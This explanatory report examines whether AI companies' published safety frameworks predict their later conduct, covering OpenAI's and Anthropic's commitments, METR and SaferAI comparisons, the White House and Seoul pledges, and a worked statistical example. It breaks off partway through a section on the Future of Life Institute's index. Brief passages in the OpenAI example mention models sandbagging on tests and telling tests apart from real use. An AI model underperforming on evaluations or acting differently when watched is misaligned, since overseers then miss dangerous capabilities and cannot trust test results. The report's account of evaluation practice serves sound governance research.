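# Do published AI safety frameworks predict what companies later do, and how can this be verified?

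## What do AI companies promise in their safety frameworks?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, test for and manage severe risks from its most capable models. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most frameworks cover three dangers: a model might help someone make a biological weapon, help someone mount large cyberattacks, or automate AI research so far that development moves too fast for people to oversee. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework and xAI has a Risk Management Framework.

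A safety framework consists largely of commitments, which are statements that the company will do a specified thing, whether or not the law can enforce them. The most characteristic commitments are conditional. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold), the company will apply a stated safeguard, such as tighter security or restricted access, or it will stop. This form lets people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become agree on what to do if it does become dangerous. Outsiders can also check later whether the company kept its commitment, provided that both the condition and the promised response are clear enough.

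### One commitment from start to finish

OpenAI's handling of biological weapons is a good example. The company first decides which capabilities to track closely. A capability qualifies only if OpenAI can identify a plausible path to harm and measure the capability, and if the harm would be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "New" means that nobody could have done the same damage at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021. Biological and chemical capabilities meet these criteria, while nuclear and radiological capabilities are on a secondary list for further research.

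OpenAI sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means help beyond what that person could have got from the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed year, each new model on the market would raise the baseline and make the next one look harmless. A model reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the engineering or synthesis of a dangerous agent without human intervention.

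OpenAI then tests the model during development and before release. Testers can't test the harm itself, so they measure abilities that should track the danger. They use quick evaluations to keep pace with frequent releases, and occasionally run deeper ones to validate the quick ones. A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which the field calls sandbagging. OpenAI responds by either finding a way of testing that overcomes this or assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's abilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities.

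Companies often conclude from tests like these that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI likewise said it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had critical cyber capabilities.

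If a model is rated High in biology, OpenAI must secure it to the company's own High standard. Before releasing the model outside the company, OpenAI must also have protections against misuse that meet a High standard. If the rating is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also writes that standard, so it decides what would allow development to resume.

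OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release a model. A Safety Advisory Group, drawn from leaders across the company, recommends which safeguards the model needs. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

Finally, to keep a record, OpenAI has adopted Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, a practice it likens to Anthropic's. The public gets a system card, which a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. To know whether leadership had overruled its advisers, a reader would need the advisers' recommendation, leadership's reply and the date of each, not just test scores.

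The wording of this example may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also describes safeguards before and after release: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

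### What the frameworks have in common

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023 and has since compared the ones companies have published. The December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies and nine policy elements.

| Element | What the company undertakes | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
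|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Define the abilities that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Guard the model's learned parameters against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limit misuse of the model's dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Halting deployment | Hold back a model if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Halting development | Stop building a model if safeguards are not ready | 8 |
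| Full elicitation | Test in a way that does not understate ability | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | Test at stated points or intervals | 9 |
| Accountability | Set up oversight of the framework | 12 |
| Updates | Revise the framework over time | 12 |

All twelve companies plan for oversight and for revising their frameworks. According to METR's lists, six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) give conditions for halting both development and deployment, five give conditions for only one of the two, and Cohere gives none.

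Two companies may include the same element in their frameworks but mean different things by it. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background, while Microsoft classes someone with a STEM education as "medium-skilled" and has a separate, lower level for low-skilled actors, so comparing the labels alone would be misleading. The commitments also differ in strength. Meta writes that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, while xAI outlines thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Meta would break its commitment by continuing development under those conditions, but it is hard to see what would violate xAI's wording.

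*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, concludes that vague commitments make it difficult to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its commitments. A company that adopted the best current practice of every peer would score 54% on the assessment's scale, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* finds that five large developers have fuller frameworks than before, but that these have "weak teeth" because some lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

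### From the White House to twelve frameworks

AI companies made their first collective promises before they published safety frameworks. On 21 July 2023, the White House announced in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* that it had secured pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

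The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies made eight commitments:

1. to have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming");
2. to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. to invest in protecting unreleased model weights;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
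5. to develop ways for users to tell when sound or images come from AI;
6. to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
7. to prioritise research on societal risks;
8. to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than those already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The text did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as the Associated Press pointed out the same day in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), carried by PBS.

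None of the eight commitments had an if-then structure. Anthropic made an if-then commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes that version as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document".

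At the AI summit in Seoul, governments made publishing a safety framework, until then the practice of a few companies, a general expectation. Sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dated 21 May 2024. They include most of the large American developers as well as Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would keep risk below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the signers committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised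 to explain how outsiders take part, if at all, in assessing whether a company adheres to its framework. The companies may change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", as long as they publish the changes and the reasons.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published frameworks, and the number was still twelve in December. A companion list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signers that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither among the twelve.

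A full count for late 2026 is hard to find, but it may well be higher because some laws now require a framework. Most of the known changes in 2026 were to existing frameworks. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has chapters on a safety roadmap and on risk reports, with rules for external review. Companies have also continued to make collective pledges. In November 2026, seven companies signed a call in Paris that covers independent evaluations and mechanisms for interrupting models, but the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). By early December, several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles", according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier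 model developers*.

### Why it matters whether companies do as they write

Anthropic (2026) still describes its policy as a "voluntary framework", but lawmakers have begun to build on these documents. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that includes its thresholds for identifying catastrophic risk. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, explaining how its practices align with both. Under both the law and the code, the company writes much of the standard that the authorities will apply to it. This is a flexible way to regulate a technology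 that changes faster than statutes do if frameworks are a good guide to conduct, but otherwise regulators will be supervising documents that reveal little about what companies do. The arrangement could even make frameworks less informative, because companies have a reason to make their promises vaguer when the state can hold them to precise ones.

### Four kinds of commitment, and what an outsider can see

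The commitments in AI safety frameworks can be grouped into disclosures, processes, actions triggered by thresholds, and resources. Each kind requires different things of a company, so outsiders can check compliance more easily for some than for others.

A disclosure commitment is a promise to publish something. The companies that signed the White House text promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Anyone can check whether a report exists and whether it appeared with the model. It is harder to check whether the report is complete, because these companies have to describe their tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as is responsible. The Seoul signers may also withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

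A process commitment is a promise to carry out an activity, such as the White House pledge of "internal and external red-teaming". Outsiders learn about the activity mainly from the company's own account. External testers can confirm that they tested the model, but not what the company did with their findings. The pledge also sets no minimum amount of red-teaming, so a single afternoon would seem to satisfy it.

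A threshold action is the "then" part of an if-then commitment, in which a company promises to apply a safeguard or stop if a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" is an example. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model and, with some effort, can probe the model's safeguards. They cannot see the test result that should have triggered the action, or a halt in training unless the company announces it, so a month-long pause looks the same to them as a month's delay. As long as no model reaches the threshold, the company keeps its promise by doing nothing, and nobody learns what it would do under pressure.

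A resource commitment is a promise of money, staff or compute (the processing capacity used to train, test and run models). The Seoul signers promised "sufficient resources" for carrying out their frameworks, and the White House signers promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". Neither text contains a figure, so a company could defend almost any level of spending as enough. A resource commitment that a company could fail to meet would have to name a share and define what it is a share of. Even then, outsiders could not check it unless the company disclosed its payrolls, budgets and data-centre usage logs.

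## What would show that a framework predicts later practice?

People who say that a safety framework predicts a company's conduct may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

People who say that frameworks predict later practice may mean only that companies with better frameworks tend to behave better. To show this, a researcher would grade each framework, measure each company's practice separately, and check whether companies with higher grades also have better practices. An investor who wants to pick the more careful of two companies needs only this correlation, whatever its cause.

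People who say a framework predicts later practice may mean that publishing it changes what the company does. Testing this would require knowing what the same company would have done had it published nothing, which nobody can observe. Researchers can approximate the comparison by following companies before and after they publish, alongside companies that never do. They can also look for an event, such as a new law, that made companies publish regardless of how careful they already were. A government deciding whether to require frameworks needs evidence of this kind.

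People who say a framework predicts practice may also mean that a reader can use its text to forecast what the company will do in a given case. To test this, a researcher could ask people to read a framework before a release and write down what they expect the company to do, then compare their accuracy with that of people who know the company equally well but haven't read the framework. A careful company may fail this test because its framework is too vague for anyone to tell whether the company would hold back a particular model. A framework may also pass without affecting what the company does, if the company wrote down what it was going to do anyway.

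Some evidence that frameworks change practice comes from company insiders. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic's policy changed what the company did. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the writing of the third version of Anthropic's. He believes that Anthropic's models now resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) on chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something like the policy. He writes that researchers prioritised a defence called Constitutional Classifiers largely because of the policy, and that it gave busy teams with different managers a common goal. Karnofsky saw this happen from inside the company, but he is judging a policy he worked on, and we can't observe what Anthropic would have done without it. He is also "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth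 the effort.

### A worked example

For a commitment to tell a reader anything about practice, this must hold:

P(practice | commitment) > P(practice | no commitment)

A framework predicts later practice if companies that promise a practice are more likely to follow it than companies that promise nothing. Counting kept promises covers only the first group. If 95% of companies that promise to test their models do so, and 95% of the others test too, the promise doesn't help predict which companies will test.

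In a hypothetical set of twenty model releases, twelve came from developers that had committed to outside testing before release, and the testing took place for nine of them (75%). The other eight came from developers that had made no such commitment, and testing took place for three (37.5%). Testing was therefore twice as common with a commitment as without one.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. Twelve of the twenty releases were tested, and there are 125,970 ways to choose which twelve. If commitments made no difference, each would be equally likely. In 14,265 of them, the committed group has at least nine tested releases, the number in the example. A two-sided test also counts results in the opposite direction that are at least as improbable, here the 6,831 in which the committed group has five or fewer. The total is 21,096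 of the 125,970, or about one in six (p ≈ 0.17).

Twenty cases are therefore too few to show whether commitments predict later practice. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the two rates runs from −4 to +79 percentage points, which is consistent with no difference or a large one. With forty cases at the same rates (18 of 24 against 6 of 16), the p-value would fall to about 0.02.

The doubling also improves forecasts modestly. A forecaster who ignored the commitments and gave every release a 60% chance of being tested, the overall rate, would have an average squared error of 0.24. Using 75% for the committed releases and 37.5% for the rest would reduce the error only to 0.21.

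The real numbers are even smaller. In METR's December 2025 count, seven of twelve frameworks included full elicitation. Suppose six of those seven companies did test this way and only one of the other five did. The rates would be 86% and 20%, but the p-value would still be 0.07. All twelve frameworks include deployment safeguards, so that element has no comparison group among the twelve.

### Why the evidence is hard to collect

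The record is small and short. Companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Researchers could get a larger sample by counting releases instead of companies. But the same managers decide on all of a company's releases, so twenty releases from four companies carry less information than twenty from separate companies.

Companies that make promises may be the ones that were already careful, which would be a selection effect. In the invented example, the committed developers might have arranged outside testing anyway. This is harmless for the investor, because the promise still identifies careful companies, but it is a serious problem for a legislator. If selection were the whole explanation, a law requiring every company to publish a framework would not make careless companies more careful. Having a framework would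 also no longer distinguish careful companies from careless ones, because every company would have one.

Companies also revise their frameworks. Anthropic's first policy let the company loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", as Williams and Freund (2026) point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The second version also allowed this when a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, so the two versions support different forecasts of the same decision. An analyst therefore has to decide beforehand which version counts, because a company that rewrites its framework just before a release and then complies with it will look perfectly predictable.

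Practice is hard to measure because outsiders mostly see what companies choose to disclose. Two years after the White House pledges, what companies had done to fulfil them remained "highly uncertain based on public information", according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Relying on disclosures could bias the comparison between frameworks and practice as well as make it less precise. A company that publishes more will tend to have both a longer framework and more visible safety work, so the two will correlate even if its undisclosed practice is no better than other companies'.

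Finally, companies rarely report crossing a threshold, and it can be unclear whether they have crossed one. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on a stricter tier of safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk in question was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky writes, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A researcher scoring an if-then commitment has to decide whether the condition was met, and in this case Anthropic itself could not say with confidence.

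The company's judgement may not be neutral either. Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a higher threshold would have meant very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself argued that this gave it a reason not to declare the threshold crossed. A company can therefore have a clean record on a demanding promise simply because it never concludes that the promise applies.

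### When a promise is informative

An economic theory dating back to a 1973 paper by Michael Spence explains when an outsider can learn something from a claim that is easy to make. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises Spence's paper, in which an employer who cannot observe ability offers higher pay to applicants with more education. This sorts the applicants correctly only if education is so much harder for the less able that the higher pay isn't worth it to them.

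*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on companies' environmental claims, applies the same test to corporate conduct. Refitting an industrial process is a costly signal, whereas endorsing a voluntary framework is what economists call "cheap talk", because it costs little regardless of how the company performs.

An AI safety framework also costs little to publish, so it can reveal something about a company only if breaking it would harm the company. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, counts such commitments as costly signals, which it defines as statements or actions that would bring the sender political, reputational or monetary losses if the sender backed down. Public commitments of this kind are called "tying hands", as opposed to "sunk costs" such as a large investment in testing facilities, which the company pays for from the start.

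A small model shows when hand-tying works. Suppose publishing a framework brings a company a benefit B, such as a better reputation. The company later breaks its promise with probability p, outsiders detect the breach with probability d, and detection costs the company C. Publishing pays if

B > p × d × C

Suppose a company gains a benefit B of 2 from publishing a framework and suffers a penalty C of 20 if outsiders catch it breaking its promise. A careful company breaks its promise 10% of the time, and a careless one 80%. If outsiders detect half of all breaches, the expected penalty is 1 for the careful company and 8 for the careless one. Only the careful company gains by publishing, so a reader can infer from a published framework that the company is careful. If outsiders detect one breach in ten, the expected penalties fall to 0.2 and 1.6. Both are less than the benefit of 2, so both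 companies publish and a reader can't tell them apart.

Vague wording lowers d because nobody can establish that a breach took place. A right to revise the text lowers C. When both are low, a company can benefit from a framework without changing what it does, which is called decoupling. We would then expect companies to do best on the promises that outsiders can see. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study with roughly this pattern: companies did most on measures such as watermarking and least on protecting model weights. But companies keep some security measures secret, so one that protects its weights well might also score badly.

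Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell short was the clearest attempt by a company to bind its future conduct, until Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Williams and Freund think the promise made releasing a model without adequate safeguards riskier for the company's reputation. They also say they had already thought a pause unlikely, so two informed readers did not expect the company to do what the text seemed to promise.

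One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* went further, arguing that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, because a pause ultimately depends on whether its leaders think it is a good idea. Karnofsky replied, in effect, that a framework never needed to be ironclad, because companies will work to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard they have publicly linked to safety. In terms of the model, they disagree about the size of C. It may well be large enough to make a company finish a safeguard but too small to make it stop a flagship model. Frameworks would then predict routine safety work much better than they predict a halt.

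*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests relying less on stated commitments and more on the signals that organisations give off while "just going about their business". This would help an investor judge a company, but it is less useful to a regulator who has to enforce a written text.

### Are the texts precise enough to forecast anything?

Even if breaking a promise would hurt a company, the promise can predict only what its wording specifies. The most detailed study of the wording is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management. They published it in December 2025 and later revised it, changing "Companies" in the title to "Providers". The 54% figure given earlier and the scores below come from the revised edition.

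The study grades twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it has reached that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. A framework gets between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

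| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
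| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice of all peers | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows a hypothetical framework that Stelling and colleagues construct by taking the highest score any company earned on each criterion. Companies could gain the most by copying one another on governance, where the median score is 20% and the hypothetical framework scores 75%. They could gain the least on analysis and evaluation, where even the hypothetical framework scores only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from banking or aviation, but that methods for setting and measuring tolerable AI risk may not exist yet. A reader needs those measurements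 to predict when a company will stop, so their absence would make forecasting harder.

Eight of the twelve frameworks score 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds, typically because they use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful. None gives a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. No framework scores above 50% on halting development when safeguards are inadequate. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so predicting what Meta will do requires knowing what rival models can do. Google DeepMind's second framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerously accelerated AI research, but its third refers only to "historical rates".

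Some passages are much more precise. Anthropic scores 100% for stating how often it will test, and Naver promises to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Ten of the twelve frameworks score at least 50% on their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. The frameworks are therefore more useful for predicting who will make a decision, and sometimes when, than for predicting the decision itself.

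In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined whether each of the framework's provisions allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. They found that the framework does not demand the evaluation of any risk. It also allows OpenAI's leadership to make decisions without its safety advisers taking part. This is a severe standard, because a company can rewrite or ignore any policy it imposes on itself. A company could also follow such a policy for years, so showing that the framework guarantees nothing leaves open whether it predicts what OpenAI will do.

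There are reasons to be careful with SaferAI's scores too. They measure how much of an ideal framework a company has written down, so a short text with a few exact promises would score badly. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, a connection disclosed in the study. Google DeepMind objected that SaferAI's earlier ratings did not account for all of DeepMind's safety efforts, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

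The scores don't measure practice. xAI is among the four top scorers for promising public disclosure of risks, yet Stelling and colleagues note that it released its Grok 4 model without a system card despite a commitment to share results. They also find that a company outside the five leading developers scores highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. They suggest that one explanation may be that such companies face less pressure to carry out what they write. If so, the boldest promises would come from the companies that least expect to have to keep them, which is the opposite of the usual worry about selection. Stelling and colleagues leave it to later research to test whether stronger commitments go with better practice.

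### The case for flexible wording

Karnofsky argues that rigid commitments can do harm in a field that changes this fast. A company that guesses wrong about the future may be bound to measures that do little for safety. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose. He worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights led it to neglect duller but broader security work. In the third version of its policy, Anthropic likewise states that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards it will then need. It acknowledges the drawback that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

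This is a reasonable defence of frameworks as a way for companies to learn, and Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording may suit that purpose. But anyone who defends frameworks this way also concedes that they are less useful for forecasting. If a company cannot say in advance which test result will lead to which safeguard, a reader of its framework cannot know either.

A company could make many of the commitments in a framework without predicting how the technology will develop. For example, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require its board to approve any release above a certain level of capability.

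## How many of their promises have companies been shown to keep?

By the end of 2024, the sixteen companies that signed the White House pledges had published enough to show that they were doing about half of what they had promised. This estimate comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Jennifer Wang and three colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored every company on every pledge. The paper is the closest thing to a count of kept promises, but both its high and low scores need careful reading.

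### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the text. They scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They used only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. On each indicator, a company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the passage describes, and 0 if they did not.

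Two of the researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. The whole team then settled the rest. Two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time, so 76% still leaves a fair amount of disagreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of it to the pledges' ambiguous wording.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average is 53% in the full text and 52% in the conference abstract.

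| Pledge | Average score | Companies scoring zero (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Help users identify AI-made sound and images | 92% | 1 |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Red-team models | 35% | 6 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protect model weights | 23% | 10 |

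A zero means there was no public evidence that the company kept the pledge. Only the pledge on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in private and still score zero on them.

One indicator for protecting model weights, for example, covers the White House text's request that companies limit access to the weights "to those whose job function requires it". To score 1, a company had to say that it restricted access to the weights themselves. Wang and colleagues did not count limits on access to code or data. OpenAI scored 1 because it had described AccessManager, a service that controls internal access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic scored 0 because its Responsible Scaling Policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights.

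Anthropic did score 1 on a neighbouring indicator, because it had said it was introducing two-party controls and other measures to protect its weights. A company that takes such measures probably also limits which employees can access the weights, so it seems more likely that Anthropic scored zero because it hadn't published this limit than because it had none.

A score of zero is more informative when a company would gain nothing from secrecy. Eight companies showed no scheme for rewarding people who report flaws in their AI systems: Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Such a scheme works only if outsiders know about it, so these zeros are better evidence of an unkept promise than any of the zeros on security.

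On the other hand, the 34% average for this pledge is too low. Companies could either set up a new scheme or add AI to an existing one, but the scorecard has a separate indicator for each, so Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta, which each did one, scored 50%. If either is enough, as the pledge's wording seems to mean, half of the companies kept this promise.

Other scores are too generous. Wang and colleagues gave full marks for watermarking by default to the eight of the sixteen companies that made no models that generate sound or images. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. Palantir also got full marks for protecting model weights because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. The average for this pledge is 17% in the abstract rather than 23% because the abstract counts Palantir as a zero. Excluding these 35 default points leaves 445 possible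 points, of which the companies earned 221, or 50%.

The points that companies earned are based on their own statements, and sometimes on little more than another promise. OpenAI got its point for advancing safety research because it had developed the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic got one for detecting insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that it has a programme for this. These points can't help show that frameworks predict practice, because the evidence of the practice is the framework itself.

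Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was doing something that undermined them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies can judge their own records even more generously. Meta says it kept its pledge to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting rather than information sharing, because they think the pledge requires sharing more than what is public. Salesforce cites a bounty programme without saying whether it covers the company's own AI systems. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done, although the page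 doesn't show that those actions are enough.

### Did signing make a difference?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. This is nearly the same comparison, because the July group consists of the forum's six members and Inflection, which scored 37%. Membership alone could earn a company two of the 30 points, because the forum shares information about risks. This accounts for up to 7 of the 33 percentage points between members and other companies.

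Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers did better because the pledges already matched how they ran their businesses, which would be a selection effect.

The scorecard cannot show whether signing changed what companies did, because all sixteen companies signed and there is no comparison group. It also doesn't separate what companies did before signing from what they did afterwards. The automated part of the search went back to the beginning of 2023, months before the first pledges, so a company could get credit for something it was already doing. For future pledges, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report after six months on what they did about each commitment, partly to reveal whether they changed anything.

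*MIT Technology Review* provides some independent support for the overall picture. It asked the seven original signers about their progress a year after they signed, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, it found evidence of work on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of work on sharing information and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. However, these findings also relied on what the companies chose to say.

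### Did the Seoul signers publish frameworks?

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework should be much easier to check, because it has a deadline and produces a document. In February 2025, just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, reported that ten of the sixteen original signers had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. The ten included Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. The Midas Project gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

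The Midas Project graded companies on the content of their frameworks as well as on whether they had published one, so a company could publish on time and still get a poor grade. It found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

Companies do better when only published frameworks are counted. According to the Midas Project, six of the sixteen original signers had fulfilled every component of the promise by the deadline. METR's list of twelve companies that had published a framework by the end of 2025 includes ten of the sixteen, but publication is only the most visible part of what they promised.

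Even ten out of sixteen overstates what the promise achieved. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, so they had already met the most visible part of the promise when they made it. The UK and Republic of Korea governments were still adding signers on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, which left the new signers little time to change their plans.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that two of the original signers, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), still had no published framework in June 2026, two years after signing and sixteen months after the deadline. These are among the clearest broken promises on record, because the companies had promised to publish a framework, which can't be done privately. The index's reviewers still gave companies without frameworks a little credit for having signed safety commitments.

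### Do companies with better frameworks test better?

The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators but does not count the promises they have kept. The indicators cover six areas, or "domains", from the safety of the companies' current products to their treatment of whistleblowers. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains closest to their expertise. They could weigh the indicators in a domain as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged their grades.

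This lets readers compare frameworks with practice. The "Safety Frameworks" domain covers how a company's framework identifies, measures, treats and governs risk, using indicators based on SaferAI's. The "Risk Assessment" domain covers tests that companies have carried out. Its six indicators are tests for dangerous capabilities, efforts to draw out a model's full ability, trials of whether a model helps people cause harm, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding flaws.

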